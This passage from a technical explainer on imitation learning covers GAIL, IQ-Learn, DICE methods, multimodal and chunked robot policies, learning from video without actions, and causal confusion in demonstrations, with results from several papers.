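One average is taken over the learner's pairs and the other over the demonstrator's. Ent(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its choices are, and λ sets how much weight the entropy gets.

The third step deals with compounding error. In the example above, the best possible discriminator outputs the learner's share of all visits to a pair. That share is 1 off course, where only the learner goes, so the cost is ln 1 = 0. For the right action on course, the share is 0.329/1.329, or about 0.25, and the cost is −1.4. A learner that takes the right action gets a cost of −1.4 now and further negative costs at every later step until it slips, for a discounted total of about −47. A wrong turn loses that whole total, so the policy update penalizes it by 47 points instead of 1.4.

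### How the game replaces inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning looks for a cost function c under which the demonstrator does better than any other policy:

max over c: [ min over π: E_π[c] − Ent(π) ] − E_demo[c]

The inner minimization is a complete reinforcement learning problem, and many older algorithms solve it again for every candidate cost, which is very expensive.

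Ho and Ermon noticed that c appears in this expression only as a multiplier on the difference between two occupancy measures. In optimization theory, such variables are called Lagrange multipliers, and they penalize violations of a constraint. Here the constraint is that the learner's occupancy measure equals the demonstrator's. Inferring c and matching the occupancy measures are therefore *dual* problems, so solving one also gives the solution to the other. If c can be any function, then inferring it and running reinforcement learning on the result produces a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Someone who wants only the policy can match the occupancy measures directly, without inferring c.

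However, the robot shouldn't match a finite record exactly, because ten deliveries leave most situations unvisited and it would have to avoid all of them. Ho and Ermon therefore add a penalty on cost functions, which determines how the method measures a mismatch. Their penalty yields the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, the sum of the KL divergences of each distribution from the average of the two. It stays finite even when the learner goes where the demonstrator never went. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates this equivalence in work on imitating several agents at once.

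### What the 2016 experiments found

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. The demonstrations came from policies trained on each task's true cost function, and each demonstration supplied about 50 state-action pairs. The table shows average scores on four of the walking and running tasks.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
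| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |

GAIL did not outperform cloning on every task. On Reacher, in which an arm moves its tip to a target, cloning scored −11 with four demonstrations and GAIL scored −67, while the demonstrator scored −4. Adding a small reward for randomness raised GAIL's score to −32.

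GAIL also needed a lot of practice. On Humanoid, it trained for 75 million steps (1,500 rounds of 50,000) to imitate about 4,000 recorded state-action pairs. Ho and Ermon described this as comparable to the amount of practice the demonstrators had needed to learn from the true cost function.

Later work makes GAIL's advantage over cloning look less impressive. Researchers usually keep only part of each demonstration, such as every twentieth state-action pair. In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) gave cloning one complete demonstration and a standard penalty on large network weights, and it nearly matched the demonstrator on similar simulated tasks. They attribute this to the tasks' deterministic physics and narrow range of starting positions, which give the learner little opportunity to drift. The 2016 results are good evidence that GAIL copes with thinned-out demonstrations,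 but weaker evidence about how badly cloning drifts.

### One scale for the whole family

Many imitation methods minimize a divergence between learner and demonstrator, but they differ in which divergence they use and what they compare. The last column shows each one applied to the learner that leaves the course 2 percent of the time.

| Method | What it minimizes | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
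| Behavioral cloning | KL divergence from the demonstrator's actions to the learner's, in the demonstrator's states | 0.02 |
| GAIL | Jensen-Shannon divergence between occupancy measures | 0.64 (maximum 1.39) |
| FAIRL | KL divergence from the demonstrator's occupancy measure to the learner's | 1.11 |
| AIRL | The same with the order reversed | Infinite |
| Moment matching | The largest gap in average score, over a set of scoring functions | 0.67, for all functions between 0 and 1 |

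AIRL, or adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, is a variant of GAIL that scores the policy differently. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* introduced a modified version, FAIRL, for a test. The divergence FAIRL minimizes is the sum of a state part and an action part, which are 1.09 and 0.02 in the example. Cloning minimizes only the action part, so any advantage of FAIRL over cloning must come from matching states.

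AIRL and FAIRL did far better than cloning. With four thinned demonstrations on Ant, they scored 6,024 and 6,607, while cloning scored 82. Cloning could probably have done better, since on the Walker task it did worse with 32 demonstrations than with 4. The order of the KL divergence made little difference by comparison, but it may matter more when people do a task in several distinct ways. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) found in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* that cloning and GAIL often blend such ways together, and that a method based on AIRL's order of the divergence did so less.

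*Moment matching* trains a robot until its averages on chosen measures equal a person's. For a delivery robot, these might be minutes and busy crossings per delivery. If the person wants to minimize some weighted sum of the two, the robot's average for that sum will also equal the person's, even though nobody knows the weights. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* that this guarantee holds only on average. A robot could hurry on the days when the person would have put safety first, go slowly on the others, and still match both averages.

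*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses moments to compare classes of methods. Methods that match per-step rewards on the learner's own runs, as GAIL does, lose at most on the order of εH, where ε bounds the moment-matching error per step and H is the horizon. Methods that match long-run values instead get the familiar bounds of εH² for cloning and μεH for DAgger, where μ is the recoverability parameter.

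GAIL's bound looks the most favorable because it requires neither an expert to consult during training nor a task where mistakes are easy to correct, but its search is harder. Matching rewards may require searching over all possible routes, and 20 corners with three possible directions at each give about 3.5 billion of them. If the set of states is fixed, the learner faces only 20 separate choices, with 60 options in total.

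A small ε can also be hard to reach. The learner in the example would have to leave the course about once in 4,850 steps, instead of once in 50, to cut its time off course from 66 percent to 2 percent. Matching occupancy measures gives training the right target, but the learner still has to make very few mistakes when a single one has lasting effects.

### What the learned score means

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not classify GAIL fully as inverse reinforcement learning, because GAIL does not recover the reward. This is a reason not to read GAIL's discriminator as a model of what the demonstrator values, even though GAIL descends from inverse reinforcement learning.

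At the fork near the depot, the person took the park path seven times in ten. If the learner takes it nine times in ten, the best discriminator outputs 0.56 for the park and 0.25 for the road, so the road has the lower cost. If the learner takes the park path only half the time, the outputs are 0.42 for the park and 0.63 for the road, so the park has the lower cost. The person's preferences are the same in both cases. The costs change because they indicate only which path the learner must take more often to match the person.

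Even the sign of the score can encourage a learner to prolong its run. Because ln D is never positive, a longer run can only lower the total cost. A robot whose run ends at the customer's door might reduce its cost by circling the block, regardless of what the person wanted.

### Learning without the game

*Inverse soft Q-learning*, or IQ-Learn, avoids the contest between two networks. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, train a single function Q(s, a), which scores an action together with everything that follows it. The policy and the reward both come from Q:

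π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[V(s′)], where V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

If Q is 0.85 higher for the park than for the road, the first formula picks the park seven times in ten, as the person does. Since Q determines both the best policy and the reward, the learner searches for one function instead of two, and in theory that search has a single optimum. This simplification is complete only for discrete actions. For continuous actions such as steering angles, IQ-Learn still needs a separate policy network, although that network is no longer trained adversarially against Q.

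Garg and colleagues gave IQ-Learn and GAIL one demonstration each and let them practice. On Humanoid, IQ-Learn scored 5,227, GAIL 233 and the demonstrator 5,313. On Ant, IQ-Learn scored 4,363, GAIL 2,299 and the demonstrator 4,700. On Hopper, the reward that IQ-Learn recovered had a correlation of 0.99 with the true one, so a reward learned this way can contain information about the goal. But it also depends on how the environment responds to actions, and Garg and colleagues warn against simply reusing it elsewhere.

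The DICE methods (from "distribution correction estimation") try to match occupancy measures without any practice. The obstacle is that every divergence between occupancy measures involves an average over the learner's own runs. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, remove that average in their method, ValueDICE, by writing the discriminator's score as a difference:

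x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ · E[ν(s′, a′)]

Along a run, the term subtracted at each step cancels the term added at the next. Only the value of ν at the start of the run remains, and the learner can estimate that from recorded starting situations.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't add information missing from the demonstrations. Li and colleagues observe that without practice, ValueDICE trains only on states the demonstrator reached, so it has no guidance about any others. They prove that when γ is 0, the cloned policy is one of its optimal solutions. The cloned policy is the only optimal solution for a similar method that uses a different distance, given one demonstration and a small discrete task. Swamy and colleagues put ValueDICE in the same class as cloning, with the same H² bound.

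ValueDICE also has practical faults. It estimates the logarithm of an average from small batches of data, which biases the updates, though Kostrikov and colleagues found that this did little harm. *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) adds that mixing in practice data to make up for a short record changes the problem the method solves. ValueDICE avoids practice, but it is still adversarial because it trains a policy against a second function, as *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes.

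Even clumsy extra recordings can supply some of the missing information, because they show what happens off the demonstrator's path. Methods such as SMODICE and DemoDICE use them, but *Dual RL* (Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) shows that these methods assume the extra data covers every state the demonstrator visits. When it doesn't, the estimated ratio between the demonstrations and the extra data is wrong, and the error spreads through the rest of training. The paper's alternative, ReCOIL, mixes the extra data into both the learner's and the demonstrator's data before comparing them, so it needs neither the ratio nor the assumption.

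### The cost of practice

Adversarial training is also unstable. Garg and colleagues write that earlier methods that account for the environment's dynamics are sensitive to settings and minor details of the code. In their tests on Atari games with 20 demonstrations, GAIL and ValueDICE still played almost at random after a million steps.

The need to practice is a larger obstacle outside simulation, because a robot that learns by comparing its own runs with a person's has to carry out bad runs before it can learn from them. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's 2025 survey covers seven adversarial methods that learn from recorded actions, and six of them train by acting in the environment.

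A learner that skips this practice and matches behavior offline is still subject to the exponential lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues. The theorem doesn't cover GAIL as Ho and Ermon ran it, because that version acts in the environment as it learns. Practice of this kind is easy for a program that writes text. The next situation is just the text so far plus one more word, so a bad run uses up only computing time.

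## How do robots learn from varied demonstrations, and from video with no recorded actions?

Practice outside simulation is expensive, so robot builders rely heavily on cloning recorded demonstrations. But people do the same task in different ways, and the largest collections of recordings are ordinary videos, which have no recorded actions.

Suppose a van blocks the delivery robot's path. In five demonstrations the person steers 20 degrees left to get around it, and in the other five 20 degrees right. A simple policy outputs one steering angle c and trains on squared error, so its average loss is

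½(c − 20)² + ½(c + 20)² = c² + 400

The loss is 400 for driving straight into the van and 800 for copying either of the person's maneuvers exactly.

Switching to the log loss doesn't help if the policy can only output a bell curve (a Gaussian). The best-fitting curve is centered at 0 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. If the van blocks everything within 10 degrees of straight ahead, a robot that samples from this curve hits the van 38 percent of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of the same averaging in drones that can pass an obstacle on either side. This averaging can also happen without demonstrations. In *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), a Gaussian policy that learned from rewards barely moved when it started between opposite goals. The fork by the park didn't cause this problem because "park" and "road" were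 separate options with nothing in between.

### Policies that can keep left and right apart

The most direct remedy is a mixture output, in which the network produces several bell curves and a weight for each. For example, it could produce one curve centered at −20 degrees and one at +20, each with a weight of one half. If each curve has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the log loss on the ten demonstrations falls from 4.41 to 2.31, so training pushes the network toward two curves. But the designer has to choose the number of curves in advance, which is hard for a two-armed robot with many joints.

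ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), a method from 2023, uses a *latent variable*, a short list of numbers z that represents how demonstrations differ. During training, an encoder network summarizes the demonstrated actions in z, and the policy predicts those actions from z and the robot's observations. If z indicates that the demonstrator went left, the policy can predict going left instead of an average of left and right. A KL penalty keeps z close to a standard bell curve, which limits how much information about the actions it can contain. At run time there are no demonstrated actions to summarize, so ACT drops the encoder and sets z to zero. The robot then makes the same choice every time it is in the same situation, but that choice may still be an average of different demonstrations, depending on what the policy learned to do at z = 0.

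Diffusion Policy, also from 2023, uses the technique behind image generators. In training, it adds random noise to a demonstrated action, and the network learns to recover the original. At run time, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until an action remains. The network still trains on squared error, the loss that led to steering into the van, but it now receives the noisy action as input, which gives some evidence of which side the original was on. If the noisy angle is 5 degrees to the right, for example, the best guess at the original depends on how much noise there is.

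| Standard deviation of the noise | Best guess at the original angle |
|---|---|
| 40 degrees | 1.2 degrees right |
| 10 degrees | 15.2 degrees right |
| 5 degrees | 20.0 degrees right |

Early steps stay near the average, and later steps move to one side. The initial random draw and any noise added along the way determine which side.

*Flow matching* reaches a similar result by training a network on straight lines, each running from a random starting point to a demonstrated action. The network learns which way to move from each point along these lines. *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (2026) writes the learned motion as dx/dt = v(x, t, s), where s is the situation and v is the velocity at point x and time t. To act, the robot picks a random point and follows the learned velocities to an action.

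*Action tokens* turn steering back into a choice among separate options, as at the fork. The designer divides the range of steering angles into, say, 256 bins and gives each bin a token. The policy predicts the next token as a language model would, so it can give half the probability to a bin on the left, half to one on the right and none to the middle.

Tokens suit *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs. A VLA is built from a network already trained on images and text. It takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs movements. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists RT-2 and OpenVLA as models that output tokens, and GR00T N1 and π0.5 as models that attach a smaller network, an "action expert", to produce continuous movements. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*,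 combine the two approaches by training π0.5 on tokens and its action expert by flow matching. A newer family, *world-action models*, predicts how the camera's view will change as well as what the robot should do.

### Do trained policies use both options?

A diffusion policy that can represent two ways of doing a task may still learn to use mostly one. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) tested a robot that could turn a T-shaped block to its target by pushing it clockwise or counterclockwise. Every training batch contained both directions equally often, yet the policies from all ten training runs could concentrate nearly all their attempts on one direction. Different runs favored different directions, so the geometry of the task didn't cause the preference.

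*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) traces the problem to the data. No two runs produce exactly the same sequence of observations, so the recordings never show two different actions in the same situation. The ten runs past the van are therefore equally consistent with a person who picks a side at random and a person who always goes left when the van is a centimeter closer to the curb.

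Always passing a van on the same side is fine as driving, but it is a failure of imitation because the policy no longer reproduces the person's mix of choices. The lost variety also matters if a later stage of training relies on the policy to explore. In practice, diffusion may help robots more by committing to one good option than by covering all of them.

### Predicting several actions at once

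ACT and Diffusion Policy also popularized *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and the robot carries out some or all of them before using a new observation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) credits the two methods with breakthroughs in what robot arms could do. It notes that leading systems now act for as long as half a second to a second without using new observations, which is called *open-loop* execution. It seems odd that this helps, because it makes the robot slower to notice changes such as a cup slipping.

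Pauses are one reason to predict actions in chunks. Suppose a person opening a drawer grips the handle, waits ten steps to be sure of the grip, and then pulls. The camera's view hardly changes during the wait, so a policy that sees only the current image learns to pull with a probability of 1 in 11 at each step. It pulls within the first five steps 38 percent of the time and is still waiting after thirty steps 6 percent of the time. A policy that predicts a long enough chunk of actions can learn the whole pause.

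Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared chunking with a *delayed* policy, which computes a new action at every step but from an observation several steps old. They trained diffusion policies on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and on four harder tasks from the Robomimic benchmark. The table shows success rates in percent, using the best chunk length and the best fixed delay they found.

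| Tasks | One action, current view | Chunk | One action, fixed delay | One action, random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

The Libero-90 result undermines the usual explanations for chunking. The delayed policy makes a fresh choice at every step, which counts against the idea that chunks help by keeping movements consistent with a single plan. It also makes as many decisions as the ordinary policy, which counts against the idea that chunks help by leaving fewer decisions at which errors can compound. Finally, a network that learned only the delayed action did about as well as one that learned whole chunks, which counts against the idea that predicting many actions teaches the network better visual features.

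The chunked and delayed policies both act on old information. The demonstrators' actions on Libero-90 were easiest to predict from the view ten steps earlier (half a second at 20 steps a second), which suggests that people were not responding only to the current view. This delay explains only part of the gain from chunking, because chunking also helped on tasks where the current view predicted the person's actions about as well as any earlier one.

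The other part concerns compounding error. An older observation looks more like the training data because the robot's own mistakes have had less time to affect it. Lazzati and colleagues prove that in the worst case, for smooth and deterministic systems, a small error can grow by a factor of order 2^H over H steps if the policy uses the current state. With chunks or delays of k steps, the factor is at most of order (k + 1)^(H/k). For H = 20 and k = 10, 2^H is about a million and (k + 1)^(H/k) is 121.

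On Robomimic, a fixed delay recovered only some of the benefit. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to *implicit ensembling*. An ensemble is a group of models whose combined predictions usually beat those of a typical member. A policy that predicts chunks of 20 actions learns to predict each action from up to 20 different observations, so it resembles 20 predictors in one. To test this, they drew a random delay at every step, which uses all these predictors without carrying out any chunk. That closed most of the gap, as the last column shows. Ensembles of separately trained policies did better still, reaching 87.6 percent on Tool Hang and 41.5 percent on Transport. On a real robot arm with three tasks, such as taking bread out of a toaster, the random delay matched or beat chunking over 50 attempts per policy.

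Averaging the chunked policy's predictions from different times, instead of picking one at random, gave only 42.2 percent on Tool Hang. Lazzati and colleagues found little variety in what their trained policies did, so the van problem, in which an average falls between two good options, is a doubtful explanation. They also found that at 50 to 60 actions a second, delayed policies no longer matched chunking unless each "action" was itself a short chunk of five.

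### Is open-loop execution necessary?

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for chunking that is unrelated to human pauses. Its demonstrator is deterministic and reacts only to the current state, which the learner sees in full. The paper assumes that the system is *open-loop stable*, meaning that the effect of a small disturbance fades without any correction. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that even in such a system, a simple policy that constantly reacts to its own small errors can make them grow exponentially. If the robot instead carries out a long enough chunk without using new observations, the system's stability shrinks the error before the policy reacts again. Zhang and colleagues prove that the total error is then at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrator's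 own runs, whatever the horizon.

The chunks needn't be very long, since the required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system. The stability assumption matters more. It tends to hold when the policy outputs target positions for the robot's hand and a fast low-level controller tracks them. When it fails, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise to some of the demonstrator's runs, much as DART does, but at a fixed scale and without estimating the learner's errors.

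Zeng and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by changing the demonstrator. They trained policies that see only the last two frames and predict 15 actions, and varied how many of those actions the robot carried out before looking again. When programmed demonstrators reacted only to the current state, looking again after every action worked best on all four simulated tasks. When the demonstrators' actions also depended on the past, carrying out more actions before looking again helped. On a furniture assembly task, they also reduced compounding error by adding corrections from a person who chose when to take over. This changed the best number of actions to carry out much less than changing the demonstrator did.

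The two groups disagree about Tool Hang. Zhang and colleagues found that longer execution helped there even with a memoryless demonstrator. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the learner had too few demonstrations, or that the problem was the demonstrator's success rate of about 70 percent, because keeping only its successful runs could make its behavior appear to depend on the past. Neither explanation is conclusive, but the theorem holds regardless.

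Zeng and colleagues address this by giving the policy more past frames as input. With enough frames, open-loop execution stopped helping and the most reactive policies performed best. But Lazzati and colleagues report that policies with a long history usually perform very poorly because there are so many possible histories. The amount of data may explain the difference, since Lazzati and colleagues had 50 demonstrations per task in simulation and Zeng and colleagues had at least 200. Lazzati and colleagues know of almost no large robot training effort since ACT without chunking.

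### Learning from video without actions

A video of a courier crossing town shows the streets going by but not the steering commands, so cloning has no actions to learn to predict. An *inverse dynamics model* fills in the missing actions. It takes the frames before and after a moment and predicts what was done in between, just as a person could tell from how the view swings whether the courier turned left or right. This is much easier than predicting what the courier will do next, because the later frames show the result. A small set of recordings with known actions is enough to train the model, and it can then label the remaining videos with actions for ordinary cloning.

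The learner can also learn from demonstrations that don't record actions. In *state-only distribution matching*, it practices against a classifier, as in GAIL, but the classifier compares pairs of successive situations instead of pairs of situations and actions. The learner has to discover by trial and error which actions produce the right changes, and it may never find the difficult ones.

*Latent actions* are a third approach. One network compresses the change between two frames into a short code, and another reconstructs the second frame from the first frame and the code. Because the code is short, it has room only for what the first frame doesn't already reveal, which is often the action. A policy learns to predict these codes from video, and a little labeled experience then links each code to a real command. But a passing car also changes the picture, so the code may describe the car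 instead of the courier.

OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) applied the first approach on a large scale to the video game Minecraft, in which players gather materials and build things. Contractors played for 1,962 hours while software recorded their keypresses and mouse movements. An inverse dynamics model trained on these recordings predicted keypresses with 90.6 percent accuracy and explained 97 percent of the variance in mouse movements. The team found about 270,000 hours of online Minecraft video, kept about 70,000 hours of clean footage, labeled it with the model and trained a policy with half a billion parameters to clone the labeled behavior. The policy played with a virtual mouse and keyboard, taking 20 actions a second.

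Without further training, the model could chop down trees, swim, hunt animals and make a crafting table, a task that takes a skilled player about 970 actions. But it made only 0.19 tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. After further cloning on recordings of contractors building a house, it made 213 times as many tables and began to make stone tools.

The team then switched to reinforcement learning, rewarding items obtained on the way to a diamond pickaxe and limiting each attempt to ten minutes. The table gives the share of attempts that produced each item.

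| Item | Trained policy | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

A learner trained by reinforcement learning from a random start earned almost no reward because it never reliably collected wood. In this project, cloning gave the learner enough of the basic skills to learn from rewards.

Baker and colleagues also found that about 100 hours of labeled play, costing around $2,000, would have been enough to train an adequate inverse dynamics model. The policy could not follow instructions, though captions steered it weakly in early experiments. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) notes that the policy's input covered only the last 6.4 seconds of play.

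### From human hands to robot hands

Minecraft is an unusually easy case because the people in the videos and the policy use the same controls. Robots have different arms, joints and fingers from the people in the videos they learn from. Most recent projects replace the inverse dynamics model with software that tracks the person's hands in three dimensions, and they treat the hand's movement as the action. Bahety, Balaji and colleagues (2025) explain in *SafeMimic* that a robot cannot simply replay these movements, because its body differs from the person's and the tracking is imprecise. Their robot starts from a single human video, tries movements close to the person's, and uses a model trained in simulation to avoid dangerous ones. If none looks safe, it backs up and tries another approach, such as a different grip.

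Larger projects train on many videos at once. Kareer and colleagues collected 14 hours of video from people wearing cameras and added it to the final training of π0.5, along with robot data for similar tasks. Each test required something shown only in the human video.

| Test | Score with robot data only | Score with human video added |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
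| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing new objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by color | 57% | 78% |

The human video helped only if the model had already learned from a wide range of robot data. Kareer and colleagues found that the network at first represented human and robot scenes separately, and that these representations overlapped more as its robot training became more varied. Human video was nearly as useful as new data from the robot itself for the eggs and the dresser, but much less useful for clearing the table.

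Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, used a far larger dataset of 20,854 hours of human video to train robot hands with 22 joints. The tasks included separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. After further training on robot demonstrations, usually 100 per task, average task completion was 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video and 0.71 with 20,000 hours. Each doubling of the video reduced the error in predicting human hand movements by about the same amount. *IronMind* (2026), which combines human video with data from other robots, likewise reports that prediction error was still falling at 10,000 hours.

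A small amount of carefully matched data also helped a lot. Zheng and colleagues added about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tasks in front of the same camera arrangement. The robot could then learn to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, scoring 0.88. Without either the large video collection or the matched data, it failed.

To isolate the effect of human video, Yuan and colleagues kept the robot data fixed and increased the video from 1 percent to 100 percent of about 1,850 hours. On recordings from a real two-armed robot, the error in predicting where the wrist would move fell by 20.2 percent for a VLA and 18.8 percent for a world-action model. Predictions of how the wrist would turn and where the fingertips would go did not improve consistently. In simulated kitchen tasks, success rose from 38.3 to 43.8 percent for the VLA and from 39.6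 to 45.4 percent for the world-action model. Each rate comes from 240 attempts, so these gains could be partly luck.

These results are less encouraging about learning finger movements from human video than those of Zheng and colleagues, whose robots did poorly when pretraining left those movements out. But Zheng and colleagues used over ten times as much video and converted human finger positions into joint angles for the robot's hand. When they used fingertip positions instead, as Yuan and colleagues did, small errors often led to impossible finger postures and made the robot lose its grip.

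Video helps least with physical contact. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that an image can show an object's shape but leave its weight and friction uncertain. It is even hard to judge how far a hand has closed once it holds something, so Kareer and colleagues didn't try to extract grip commands from their videos. Their robot learned from robot data alone when to open and close its gripper.

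## What goes wrong when the demonstrator knows something the imitator does not?

Demonstrations often leave out something the demonstrator knew. A video doesn't show how firmly a hand is gripping, although the person in it could feel the grip. The person steering the delivery robot may have heard on the radio that a bridge is closed, but the record shows only the detour. Researchers call the resulting errors causal confusion, hidden confounding or delusion, and sometimes use these terms interchangeably. But the problems are different, and fixing one may not fix the others.

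### When an extra input makes the policy worse

Causal confusion can arise even if the record contains everything the demonstrator used, because the record may also contain something misleading. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, in which a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard during training can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. On the road, though, the light comes on only after the policy brakes, so a policy that relies on the light never brakes. With the dashboard covered during training, the same network has to learn to react to pedestrians instead.

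*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) describes the mistake as predicting a cause from its effect. It suggests that cloning should instead predict what the demonstrator would do if someone put them in a given situation. For example, switching the brake light on by hand would not make a driver brake.

De Haan and colleagues produced the problem on purpose by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the policy's input in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. They trained other policies with the same network and demonstrations but without the previous action. All the policies predicted the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly on recordings kept out of training. With enough demonstrations, the policies that didn't see the previous action approached the demonstrator's score, while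 those that did see it needed many more demonstrations or never came close. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had the lower prediction error but also the lower score. So choosing a policy by its error on held-out data, as is usual in supervised learning, can mean choosing the worse one.

An imitator can predict most actions by repeating the previous one, because people rarely change what they are doing. Suppose the delivery robot makes ten decisions a second and the person changes the command once every five seconds. Repeating the last command is then right 98 percent of the time, but a robot that starts from a standstill and repeats "stop" never leaves the depot. Researchers call this the *copycat problem*. It can occur even without a number on the screen, because a few past frames show whether the car was slowing down.

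De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. A policy that was given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator's actions better than one that wasn't, but it drove about half as far (145 against 269) and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, though the collision counts varied widely. The same problem may partly explain why robot policies given a long history of observations often do badly.

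### Finding out which inputs matter

De Haan and colleagues propose training one network to act under every possible choice of which inputs to ignore, then finding the right choice by experiment. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ choices, so they fit a simple model that estimates how much each input helps or hurts. The learner can run the candidate policies and compare their total rewards. On the two control tasks, this closed most of the gap within tens of runs, whereas GAIL needed about 1,500 on the one where they tried it. Alternatively, the learner can ask the demonstrator about the states where the candidates disagree most. This took far fewer questions than DAgger on the control tasks but didn't work on the Atari games.

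The more successful version needs a reward, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary. Both versions also need inputs that the learner can switch off one at a time, so another network first has to split a camera image into separate factors.

People can also show a learner what to ignore. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) used an eye tracker to record where players looked during 1,160 minutes of Atari play, and added a training loss that pushed the network to respond most strongly to the same parts of the screen. When the previous action was displayed on screen as a number, this raised scores by an average of 27 percent over plain cloning. But in 11 of the 15 games the policy still scored below a plain clone that had never seen the number, so the gaze data undid only part of the harm from displaying the previous action. Banayeeanzade and colleagues add that their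 method isn't designed for the copycat problem, which concerns time rather than where on the screen a player looks.

*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) lets demonstrators attach markers to the objects that matter and name them aloud. The method hides the rest of each training image, and a second network then learns to extract the same information from the full image, so the robot needs no markers once it works alone. In simulation, robots trained this way were much better than several alternatives at picking up a block from parts of the table that the demonstrations had not covered.

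### When the reason is missing from the record

Ignoring inputs cannot help if the record lacks the information the demonstrator acted on. Suppose the bridge is closed on three days in ten. The person hears about the closures on the radio, detours on exactly those days, and therefore never reaches a closed bridge. The robot has no radio, so even a perfect clone detours on a random 30 percent of days. It drives to a closed bridge on 21 percent of days (0.3 × 0.7) and makes a needless detour on another 21 percent, even though it detours as often as the person does.

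The closure is a *hidden confounder*, something the imitator cannot see that affects both the demonstrator's action and what happens next. A *causal diagram* draws an arrow from each cause to its effect, so one arrow runs from the closure to the choice of route and another from the closure to whether the parcel arrives. Removing either arrow makes the problem go away. If the person chooses by a private coin toss that has no bearing on the delivery, a clone that tosses its own coin does equally well. The problem also goes away if the person learns of the closure only from a road sign that the robot can see, because the robot then has the same information about the closure as the person.

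*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) uses the *sequential π-backdoor criterion*, a general version of this test from earlier work. For each action, it checks whether some set of visible inputs blocks every connection between the action and the final outcome except the action's own effects. If so, the imitator should clone from those inputs and leave out the others, some of which would make the imitation worse.

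One of their tasks shows how. A simulated four-legged "ant" walks through a maze in a wind. The demonstrator sees which way the ant is facing, while the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. In the diagram, the compass connects the two ends of a chain:

outcome ← wind → compass reading ← direction faced → action

The wind and the ant's direction are unrelated, so the chain normally carries no information. Once the compass reading is known, they become related, because a needle pointing east means either that the ant faces east or that the wind has pushed the needle. A clone that uses the compass therefore learns a rule that holds only for the winds in the demonstrations. The table gives success rates in percent after the wind changed. The "humanoid" rows cover a similar task with ground tremors and a vibration sensor.

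| Task | Demonstrator | Cloning, all inputs | Cloning, selected inputs | IQ-Learn, all inputs | IQ-Learn, selected inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 0.0 | 84.3 |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 58.9 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 2.4 | 19.1 |
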